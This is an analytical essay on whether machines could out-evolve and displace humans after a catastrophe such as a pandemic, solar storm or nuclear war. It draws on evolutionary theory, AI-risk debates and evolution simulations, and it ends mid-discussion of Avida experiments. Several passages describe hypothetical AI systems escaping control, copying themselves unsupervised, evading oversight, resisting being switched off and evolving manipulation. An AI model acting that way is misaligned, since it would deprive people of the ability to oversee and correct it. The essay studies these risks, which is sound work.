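# Could Machines Outcompete Humans by Evolving Faster After a Catastrophe?

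## The question and what it assumes

The question is whether machines that survived a global catastrophe would adapt to the changed world faster than the surviving humans, and outcompete them. A catastrophe here is an event that kills a large share of humanity, destroys much of its industry, or both. The machines could be any artificial systems that can persist, copy themselves or improve themselves, such as a fleet of robots or a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate computers). One population outcompetes another when it takes so much of something both use, such as electricity or land, that the other shrinks. This can happen without any attack, hostility or even awareness.

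Nobody has tested this directly, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers do have evidence on parts of the question from biology, computer simulation, history and engineering. A machine population that could adapt in a day to what takes people a century would gain nothing from its speed if the electricity failed in the first week. The speed of evolution still tends to get the attention, probably because machines look strongest there.

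### What natural selection requires

Natural selection is the spread of inherited traits whose bearers leave more copies than others do. The standard account applies to more than plants and animals. In *The Units of Selection*, the American biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (unequal reproduction). A population will evolve as long as all three hold. Strictly, offspring must inherit fitness, which is the average number of surviving offspring a type leaves in a given environment.

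In one of Lewontin's examples, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, which supplied variation. Later copies inherited those mistakes because the enzyme used the faulty molecules as templates. To make reproduction unequal, the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying. Ordinary RNA then took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity, while one mutant took 2.0. At those rates, if the ingredients never ran short, an hour would multiply the ordinary RNA about 25,000 times and the mutant about a billion times. Without the interfering substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A type's fitness depends on its environment. A catastrophe matters to the argument because it changes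 the environment, and a type that had no advantage before may do best afterwards.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give examples of the same conditions in software. There is variation because many developers build AI systems with different features. Developers base new models on their most successful ones, and rivals imitate them, which is a kind of inheritance. Reproduction is unequal when, for example, a social media company keeps and refines a recommendation algorithm that holds its users' attention and drops one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that, under these conditions, selection will tend to produce AI systems with selfish traits.

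Lewontin's account of selection specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so it can apply to copied files as well as to genes and culture. In the software examples, people do all the copying and choosing. The process still counts as selection, as dog breeding does, but its dependence on people becomes a serious problem if a catastrophe kills those people. Whether AI systems can copy themselves unaided is a factual question, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which they already have.

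Lewontin also separates evolution from competition. Suppose two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster. Its share of the population rises, so natural selection is occurring, but neither strain takes anything from the other. Machines could likewise evolve quickly and leave people no worse off. Anyone who thinks machines would displace people by evolving faster still has to say what the two populations would be short of.

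### Learning, evolution and systems that do both

Learning is change within one individual in response to experience, while evolution is change in the make-up of a population over generations and can happen without any individual changing. A woman who works out how to filter river water after the taps run dry has learned something, but her genes haven't changed, so her children won't be born knowing it. A language model learns during training, when a program adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. If engineers copy those weights into a successor, it starts out with what the first model learned.

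Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who wrongly thought that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Software can inherit this way because a file of weights preserves whatever training put into it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, add agent-directed evolution, in which a system generates variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best and decides how much searching to do. In their mathematical model, each of these additions speeds up adaptation if learning is effective enough.

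Lamarckian evolution is available to people as well as machines. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin pointed out in *Artificial Life* (1990) that human culture is essentially Lamarckian, since the woman with the water filter can teach her children and her neighbours. They credit culture with taking people to the moon within perhaps fifty thousand years, a period in which biological evolution does comparatively little. After a catastrophe, machines would therefore have to beat the rate at which survivors invent, teach and copy. Human genetic change is much slower, and mostly irrelevant over a few decades.

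### Three kinds of catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events that would leave people and machines in very different positions.

A pandemic would kill people but leave power stations and data centres standing. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer and two colleagues were studying a hostile AI that tried to cause extinction, but the arithmetic is the same for a natural disease. A pandemic seems the most favourable catastrophe for machines because they would keep their hardware while most of their potential rivals died, but the dead would include the people who deliver fuel, replace failed components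 and keep the cooling running. The outcome would then depend on whether the machines could learn to maintain themselves before they broke down.

A severe solar storm does roughly the reverse. An eruption on the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives unwanted currents through long power lines and can damage the large transformers that a grid depends on. The storm does not directly harm people on the ground. Billions of people would still be there, with their skills, while a great many machines would have no electricity. People would also decide what to switch back on first, and would presumably choose water pumps and hospitals before data centres. Machines look weakest in this scenario, even if they could evolve quickly with the power on.

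A nuclear war would damage both humans and machines. In Scientific American, Vermeer judges that even if someone launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when soot blocks sunlight) to reach everyone. It is harder to guess which machines would survive. Computers don't need food, but the soot that ruins harvests also dims solar panels, and data centres need the grids and factories that a war would target. The answer depends on how much survives on each side. A war that left a working chip factory and few people nearby would be a different case from one that left farming villages and no factories.

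These categories increasingly overlap over time. Neglect after a pandemic would gradually wreck machines, and a long blackout after a solar storm would kill people who depend on pumped water or refrigerated medicine. Still, the starting conditions differ enough that a single answer for all catastrophes is probably wrong.

### What would have to be true

For machines to displace people after any of these events, five things would all have to hold.

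1. The machines survive the event. This is mostly a matter of engineering: where the hardware sits, what it can withstand, and what kind of damage the catastrophe does.

2. They keep power and working parts. Estimates of how much energy computation and evolution use bear on this, as do records of how often hardware fails when nobody repairs it. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann sketched a machine that could build a copy of itself, and he imagined it, as Farmer and Belin recount, in surroundings filled with spare parts. After a catastrophe the stock of parts might be large, but it would be finite unless something went on making them.

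3. They reproduce with inherited variation, or else improve themselves. Tests of AI systems that copy or modify their own software are the most direct evidence. Those tests concern software, though, and a program that has copied itself onto every working computer can only spread further if somebody or something builds more computers.

4. They adapt faster than people do. Three kinds of evidence meet here: simulations in which digital populations go through mass extinctions, mathematical models of selection and learning, and the historical record of how quickly human societies have recovered from plagues, famines and wars.

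5. They compete for something people need. If robots multiplied in a desert on sunlight that nobody else was using, they could satisfy every other condition and displace no one. Models that follow human and AI populations together are the main source of evidence, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about how much each side relies on the other.

All five conditions must hold, and strength on one does not make up for failure on another. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and it is surely too high for some catastrophes.

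The conditions also interact. For example, machines that depend on people for parts have a reason, or at least face selection pressure, to leave those people alive, which is the oldest point in the debate.

### From Butler to Farmer and Belin

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life and that people were "creating our own successors". It is unclear how seriously he meant this; he ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. He also suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals. His example was the pocket watch, which had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century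 and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

Butler expected machines to become supreme but to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need human help to reproduce, feed and recover from breakdowns. He wrote that if every animal in Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that if mankind came to an end, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". This answers the pandemic case, and it still looks right for machines that cannot make or repair themselves. But Butler thought machines would depend entirely on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Butler's remark about dependence and find that it holds only under certain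 conditions, which growing machine autonomy could remove.

By the time Farmer and Belin's essay was published in 1991, computer viruses offered a more lifelike example than a watch. They copied themselves from disk to disk using the host computer's energy, and in 1988 one had halted computing at many American universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin judged that viruses had most of the properties of life but could not yet evolve by themselves. Human programmers wrote the improved versions, because a random change to a program almost always breaks it, whereas living things tolerate small changes fairly well. They thought that overcoming this brittleness would require programs that could learn and could write other programs.

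They expected artificial life to emerge fully by about the middle of the twenty-first century, if a few conceptual breakthroughs came, and then to evolve extremely fast. A machine's equivalent of a genome would be a readable, editable file, so designed improvements could pass straight to the next generation. People would do the editing at first, but the machines might later do it themselves, which the essay acknowledges could lead to competition with humans. The essay also cites a NASA study of self-reproducing aluminium mines on the moon, which concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start one. They wrote that "machines thrive where humans perish", but they were describing outer space, where sunlight is reliable and no catastrophe has damaged the factories.

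Farmer and Belin thought that artificial successors could turn out wiser than people, but their darkest case is close to the question here. They warned that an escalating war between artificial armies would destroy the countries that fought it and leave behind self-reproducing machines that were perhaps more hostile than their makers. They did not explain where those machines would get power and parts once the countries that built them were gone.

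## Arguments from evolutionary theory

Farmer and Belin did not explain why the machines left over from their war would treat people worse than Butler's kindly masters would. One answer is that machines could become hostile without anyone making them so, because selection will favour machines that put their own spread first. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues this at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). But he is describing companies and armies competing in a working economy, and a catastrophe would upset several of his premises, not always in the machines' favour.

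### Why selection might favour machines

Hendrycks begins by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many different agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rather than a single all-powerful one, because an army and a household want different things. Inheritance needs only resemblance. Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they reuse the data and designs that worked before. Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

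change in average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] ÷ w̄

In this equation, z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The covariance term, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes between parent and copy, such as those caused by mutation or, in software, deliberate redesign. As Hendrycks points out, the equation does not require exact copies. But it is an accounting identity, so it cannot predict which traits will spread.

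Hendrycks's argument also needs the premise that selection tends to reward selfishness. He uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for infanticide spread without any lion intending to spread them. In software, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and customers will adopt more copies of it. Likewise, a system embedded in a firm's daily operations is hard to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove.

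Altruism evolves too, and Hendrycks considers several ways it might extend from machines to people. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but he thinks AI systems far more capable than humans would get little in return. Under Hamilton's rule, animals also help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. A person and a program have zero relatedness, so no benefit to the person could outweigh the cost to the program. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, but a group made up only of AI systems would beat a mixed one unless the humans contributed something, and Hendrycks doubts that they would.

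After a catastrophe, AIs might benefit from cooperating with humans. People who can replace a cooling pump or splice a cable are extremely useful to a data centre that cannot do it alone. Hendrycks limits reciprocity to the period when humans can benefit AIs, and a collapse could prolong that period or bring it back.

Hendrycks's remaining premise is that machines will be fitter than people. Microprocessors run about a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, a machine would have about 11 days to think for each second a person had. It could also copy itself exactly, whereas people need nine months and then around twenty years to produce a working adult. Hendrycks concludes that an AI could adapt as much in hours as biological evolution does in hundreds of thousands of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime.

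Those figures describe machines that nobody has yet built. Developers currently take about three months to a year to train and release a model, or 80 to 320 generations in eighty years. Agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions can change much faster because nobody has to retrain the underlying model, but making new chips still requires a factory. Hendrycks also compares machine evolution with human genetic evolution, although machines would really be competing with human cultural evolution.

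In Hendrycks's account, economic and military rivalry determines which AI agents spread: companies and governments adopt the most effective agents and drop oversight to save time and money, because they lose to their rivals if they refuse. A catastrophe severe enough to destroy the companies would end that rivalry. Shortages of electricity and parts might take its place, but they would favor different traits. An agent that had spread because customers liked it would lose that advantage if those customers died.

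### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate two situations that Hendrycks treats together. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists and Steels is an AI researcher; the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

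Breeding software is already routine. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), an essay on the paper, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry traces genetic algorithms to the 1960s. These programs vary a set of candidate solutions, score them, keep the best and repeat. AI developers now treat prompts and entire models in much the same way. The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world, always run in a sealed environment, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets these programs a goal, yet Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between them.

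Müller and colleagues think some research is moving from breeding towards the ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The process is open-ended and improves the system's own ability to write code. Boudry objects that people still decide which agents have descendants, because they chose the programming problems used as tests. He seems right about this example, since the agents that multiply are the ones that fix bugs, as the experimenters wanted.

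Müller and colleagues warn about what happens once that control fails. They write that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even among very simple systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Half-successful attempts at control make things worse, because they select for whatever is best at evading them. Antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria in this way.

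Machines could also evolve faster than organisms in either setting, through Lamarckian inheritance and deliberate redesign. Both advantages belong to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes between parent and copy. In plants and animals that term usually contributes little to fitness, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A designer who can tell what will work could make it large and positive. After a catastrophe, however, the learning that machines inherited would describe the world as it was before. A language model trained on the whole internet would have detailed information about power grids, but it would need sensors, robots or people to find out which substations were still standing.

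The paper's most ambitious claim is that evolvable AI could be a new major evolutionary transition. Biologists use this term for changes in what evolves, as when ancient microbes merged to form complex cells, or single cells began to live and reproduce as one body. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. In the institute's summary, Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

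Earlier evolutionary transitions support "dominate" more than "replace". Single-celled organisms are still everywhere, long after some of their relatives evolved into animals. Most transitions combined some existing units into a larger one and left many others living as before. AI might break this pattern because it would not be made of humans as a body is made of cells, but that difference also makes the earlier transitions a weak guide to AI.

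### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad sense of natural selection, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI evolves, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

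Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Copies can be more or less exact, change can come in small steps or large leaps, and traits can pass only from parent to offspring or also between unrelated lines, as when one company copies another's idea. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. They consider AI development only marginally Darwinian because it involves large leaps, constant borrowing and a lot of direction.

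People currently select AI for traits that are close to the opposite of selfishness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive, even sycophantic. Boudry and Friederich add that fierce competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. They concede that regulators may find AI harder to control, because it has many more uses than an aircraft and its inner workings are harder to understand.

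Müller and colleagues answer that livestock and crops are a poor comparison for AI. Farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour and the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which has kept humans in charge. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed the best grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. This isn't very reassuring, since a chess program can use its skill only to play chess. A general agent would need some of the same skills that make it useful, such as writing code and finding security holes, to copy itself somewhere it should not be.

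Their exchange continued in July 2026, when Müller and colleagues pointed out that people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) but notes that the same was true of all breeding until recently; people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. He also denies that the deceptive behaviour researchers have seen in language models is the evolved kind. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, but he does not think a deployed model's future spread depends on whether it fools anyone.

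Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might develop AI to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of its reproduction. Their argument is therefore less reassuring after a nuclear war than after a pandemic, because military systems hardened against attack may be more likely than others to survive.

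### When the breeders are gone

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the domestication reply depends on people remaining in control. If AI systems began to copy themselves unsupervised, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, the systems would "go feral" and blind selection could take over. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger to human societies could then be grave. In his 2026 essay, Boudry goes further and considers it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or on purpose.

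A catastrophe that killed its breeders would free a domesticated organism only if it could reproduce without them. Pigs and pigeons do very well in the wild, but maize does not, because its kernels stay wrapped on the cob and somebody has to plant them. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues similarly that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help, and keep getting better at it. By that standard, present-day AI is like maize, because it runs on chips from a small number of very complicated factories.

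The software alone might be closer to the pigeon. Suppose a pandemic leaves some data centres running and an agent that can copy itself gets loose in them (later tests of such copying bear on how likely this is). No human would be choosing among the copies, so this would be an ecosystem scenario, but the available hardware would shrink every time a power supply failed. Selection would still need variation, and digital copying would provide little, because computers check files for errors and can reproduce them perfectly. Cells make at most about one mutation for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, but that is enough for evolution. Most of the variation in the software would have to come from agents that deliberately altered themselves or their copies. Boudry and Friederich note that such evolution would not be blind, because the agents could plan it.

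If the machines' evolution were blind, it might well destroy them. A program that spent processing time on keeping the cooling system going would benefit every program in the building, including those that used the time to copy themselves. The copiers would spread and the maintenance would stop. Hendrycks himself makes the general point that altruists tend to lose ground to those who exploit them, even when everyone ends up worse off. The outcome might be different if many sites were cut off from each other, since the sites where programs happened to cooperate would last longer. But isolation would also stop improvements from passing between sites, and AI development is fast largely because improvements are shared.

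*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will act as breeders of AI, at least initially, by deciding which systems get computing resources. People would still have this control after a solar storm that took down most of the grid, and they would probably be much stricter about which systems they let reproduce.

It is also unclear how much of AI's tameness would survive without the people who bred it. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that there can be feral AI but no wild AI, just as feral dogs descend from animals that people bred and still wag their tails. Lo and Zhao are less hopeful, arguing that once restrictions on deployment end, selection again favours whatever reproduces best, so past control cannot guarantee future behaviour. Both could be right, depending on how much time passes. Boudry thinks that a drive for dominance would take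 thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. At present rates of training and release, a thousand generations would take between 250 and 1,000 years, which is longer than any unrepaired computer is likely to last, but programs that altered their own copies every hour would need only about six weeks.

Boudry also argues that evolutionary arms races rarely end in total victory. Computer viruses have not destroyed computing, parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, and he expects docile AI to help hunt down feral AI. His argument holds for a society with a functioning security industry, but a catastrophe would probably remove that industry. Parasites are also an awkward comparison because they need their hosts and so tend to spare them, while self-sufficient machines would not need people. A parasite that has other hosts to live on can be much more destructive, as shown by the fungus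 that has wiped out dozens of frog species.

### Incompatible habitats and merged lineages

Remmelt Ellen, who helps to run the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes an argument about machinery that can maintain and reproduce all its own parts, whatever its goals. The machinery's components would vary, and every variant would affect its surroundings in ways that no designer could entirely predict. Variants whose effects happened to help similar hardware last or multiply would become more common. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions. Water and oxygen corrode metal, while chipmaking uses extreme heat and poisonous gases. Ellen argues that, over a long enough period, selection would push the environment towards conditions that suit machines and in which people could not live. He does not think that any built-in control could correct for this indefinitely.

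The mechanism is possible and doesn't require anyone to intend harm. But it is slow, and it assumes that machines can already do without people, which a catastrophe would put in doubt. Chipmakers also create the conditions they need indoors. Sealing a room takes far fewer resources than drying out a planet, so selection for reproduction that uses few resources might favour well-sealed rooms. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, begins with the same difference between the two habitats but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Sherwin argues that because such different environments suit AI and living things, the harm to biology might be minimal if both behave intelligently. Ellen's position is stronger if machines' waste and heat leak out faster than anything can contain them, while Sherwin's is stronger if machines have somewhere else to go.

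The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose an outcome in which neither humans nor AI displaces the other. They suggest in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of their 2025 paper, that the two might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once fused to form the complex cell. An earlier paper by Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how this could work. If children inherited copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices as well as their parents' genes, whatever made one family's partnership with AI more successful than another's would pass to the next generation. Selection could then act on the partnership as a whole.

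Mutual dependence alone would not merge people and machines. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) treats cooperation and reliance on shared information as signs that a system is changing, but not as proof that a new centre of control has formed. A collapse would make people and machines more dependent on each other in some places, such as a valley where villagers maintained a hydroelectric dam and software ran it. But it would also threaten the inheritance that Rainey's scheme requires, because a human generation lasts about 25 years and a village that couldn't get new devices might have none left to hand on. Merging therefore seems more likely in a rich, stable world than in a ruined one. It also isn't necessarily good for both partners. The bacteria that became our mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes.

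### From faster evolution to displacement

Rapid evolution alone has never been enough to displace humans. In ideal conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes, or about 650,000 times in a human generation of 25 years. Bacteria have had that advantage for as long as humans have existed. They have killed a great many people, but the human population has grown to more than eight billion, partly because most bacteria live on things humans do not need.

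Two populations that depend on the same limited resource, in the same way and the same place, cannot both persist indefinitely. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on a shared food supply, and one died out. When he grew the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

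The American ecologist David Tilman developed a rule that predicts which of two populations competing for one resource will win. Suppose a population gains members at a rate g(R), which rises with the amount R of the resource still available, and loses them at a rate m. Its size holds steady when the resource is at the level R* where g(R*) = m. The population with the lower R* wins, because it can keep growing after the other has started to shrink. Faster reproduction with no change in R* only brings the result sooner. Evolution helps a competitor win if it lowers R*, by making each individual need less of the resource or last longer.

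Under this rule, machines would fare badly after a collapse. If nobody can make new chips, g is zero however much electricity there is, so no R* exists and the machine population declines at its failure rate m. People can live without electricity, as nearly everyone did before the late nineteenth century, although far fewer could live that way than are alive now. Machines that took all the power could therefore shrink the human population, perhaps severely, without eliminating it.

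The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research presents it as almost certain that an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert resources people need to survive, because AI systems and humanity use common resources. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists these as energy, computing power and data. Survivors of a collapse would have little use for computing power or data, but they would need energy, and a working dam, a field of solar panels or a tank of diesel could run either a server hall or a water pump. Cooling systems and people might draw on the same river. Machines and people would both need copper wire, batteries, motors and transformers, and at first would mostly take them from the same ruins. Skilled labour may be the scarcest resource, since an electrician can't restore a hospital and a data centre at the same time. A machine population that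 needs electricians would also harm itself by driving them out.

Machines have no direct use for food or farmland, which people would need most. They might still compete with people for land by covering fields with solar panels, but only after they had started to make panels and chips in large numbers. Until then, a shortage of parts would probably limit machines before their demand for energy did people much harm. The claim that a self-replicator will "sooner or later" take what people need is reasonable for machines that have factories, but machines without them may run out of parts first.

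Evolutionary theory cannot predict which shortage would come first, because that depends on how quickly hardware fails, how much power each side needs and what survives the catastrophe. It also cannot predict how much unsupervised copying would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between these two scenarios useful but complain that it has no measurable boundary, and they want regulators to assess how much a deployed system can evolve. The direction of selection is also uncertain because it depends on how long machines would continue to need human mechanics, which Lewontin's conditions do not determine.

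## Simulations of evolution under mass extinction

A catastrophe would destroy many machines as well as many people, and evolutionary theory does not settle whether such a loss would speed up the survivors' evolution or set it back. Researchers can study this in simulations by killing most of a population as often as they like and rerunning the same history without the killing.

The best-known result suggests that mass extinction speeds up evolution. In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) found that repeated extinctions made simulated populations more evolvable. Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage, a line of individuals that share inherited traits, to produce descendants with new kinds of traits or behaviour. It differs from fitness because a fit organism may leave many copies of itself without producing any descendants that can live in ways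 it could not.

### Why random extinction can favour evolvability

In Lehman and Miikkulainen's simpler model, each organism has only a niche and an inherited chance that its offspring will shift to a neighbouring niche, with no body, brain or task. A niche is a way of living that supports a limited number of individuals. The model represents niches as the squares of a 401-by-401 grid, about 160,000 in total. The chance of shifting represents evolvability, on the assumption that living in a new way requires new traits. A single ancestor starts in the central square with a 2.5 percent chance of shifting, and small mutations occasionally raise or lower that chance in its descendants. Every organism has two offspring per generation, and when a square is full, the program discards the surplus.

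Without extinctions, average evolvability rises for about 2,000 generations and then levels off. While some squares are empty, the lineages that shift most often reach them first and multiply there. Once every square is full, newcomers cannot get in, so shifting often no longer helps.

Lehman and Miikkulainen then added extinctions that emptied all the occupied squares except five chosen at random. The extinctions came every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations, or at random intervals within that range, and the researchers ran each version 50 times. Average evolvability kept rising in every version with extinctions, and ended highest in the one with the most frequent extinctions.

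The extinction favours no lineage, because a square's chance of survival does not depend on which organisms live there. But it reopens space, and as organisms from the five surviving squares spread into it, the lineages that shift more often take more of the grid. A lineage that holds more squares is more likely to have at least one spared in the next extinction. In the UT Austin press release *Computer Scientists Find Mass Extinctions Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman says that a diversified lineage has "more entries in extinction's lottery".

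Suppose only two lineages are left, and the faster one fills 80 percent of the grid when the next extinction occurs. The chance that all five surviving squares belong to the faster lineage, which would eliminate the slower one, is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The chance that the slower lineage holds all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000.

The effect therefore builds up over repeated cycles of killing and refilling. After a single extinction, the more evolvable survivors would have an advantage only while there was room to spread. Once the grid filled up, progress would presumably stall as before. Repetition matters more than severity. In 20 further runs with milder extinctions, evolvability still rose, but by less.

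### Robots in mazes and on two legs

In the grid model, evolvability is a number attached to each organism, so the result follows partly from how the researchers set the model up. Their second model is a better test because evolvability has to emerge from what simulated robots do. It uses a standard method described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010). A genome sets the strength of the connections in a small neural network, which turns sensor readings into motor commands. Mutated copies of some genomes form the next generation. In one experiment with real wheeled robots, most evolved in under 100 generations to drive around a looping maze without hitting the walls.

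Lehman and Miikkulainen simulated a wheeled robot in a difficult maze and a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could before falling over. A robot's niche was the square of floor where it ended up, out of 400 squares in the maze and 1,600 in the walking task. As a result, robots that failed in unusual ways stayed in the population. Miikkulainen describes a robot that leaps forward on one leg and falls flat. One of its descendants may put out the other leg, and a later one may run by a kind of controlled falling.

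To measure evolvability, the researchers made 200 mutated copies of a robot's genome and counted how many different squares the copies reached. Extinctions again spared five niches and came either every 300, 600 or 900 generations or at random intervals in that range. The regular schedules produced 16, 8 or 5 extinctions over 5,000 generations. The researchers ran each version 60 times for each robot.

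In both tasks, every extinction schedule produced more evolvable robots than runs without extinctions. Robots also filled more niches in the ten generations after an extinction late in a run than after one early in the run. One would expect this if extinctions were selecting for lineages that spread quickly.

The results on the tasks were weaker. Only the 600-generation schedule did significantly better than no extinctions at both walking and solving the maze, although no schedule did significantly worse at either. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggest that the interval between extinctions may need tuning in such short simulations. Survivors of a real catastrophe could not tune it. The best single walker came from the 300-generation schedule and went almost twice as far as the best one evolved without extinctions, but the best of 60 runs is a poor guide to how a typical run performs.

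The UT Austin press release reports that the researchers killed the robots in 90 percent of the niches. The procedure in the paper was usually much harsher because it spared only five niches, which would be 10 percent only if robots had occupied 50. If they had occupied every niche, an extinction would have emptied about 98.8 percent of the niches in the maze and 99.7 percent in the walking task.

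Engineers have since used artificial extinctions, with mixed results. In *Improving Neuroevolution Using Island Extinction and Repopulation*, Lyu, Karns and colleagues (2020) evolved neural networks that predict how a quantity will change over time. They kept the networks in separate groups, or islands, some of which tended to stop improving. Wiping out islands and repopulating them produced better networks than two standard methods. In *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025) tried periodic extinctions on four simulated robot tasks, each time keeping a random 5 percent of the population. Extinctions helped in the two mazes but made no significant difference to walking or running, so these results only partly agree with the earlier study.

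A maze can trap an evolving population, because the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. Robots that head straight for the goal score well at first and crowd into a dead end. An extinction clears them out, so it helps most when the population is stuck. Machines designed for the world before a catastrophe might well be stuck in the same way. But Coiffard and colleagues also saved the best robot at every extinction, and a real catastrophe might not spare the best machine.

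### Sudden killing and long scarcity

The extinctions in these robot studies make room for the survivors but don't change their environment or tasks. A catastrophe would probably change the environment too, and for machines the most likely change is a long shortage of electricity and parts. The biologist Gabriel Yedid compared these two kinds of disaster in his 2007 dissertation, *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, supervised by Richard Lenski and Charles Ofria at Michigan State University. He used Avida, which, like Tierra, is a simulated world where short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

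Programs in Avida get extra processing time for performing logical operations, as long as the resource tied to each operation lasts. Yedid arranged the resources as a food web. He supplied only the two resources that the simplest operations use up. Programs performing those operations released by-products that other programs needed for harder operations, and so on up to EQU, the hardest. EQU compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks where they agree.

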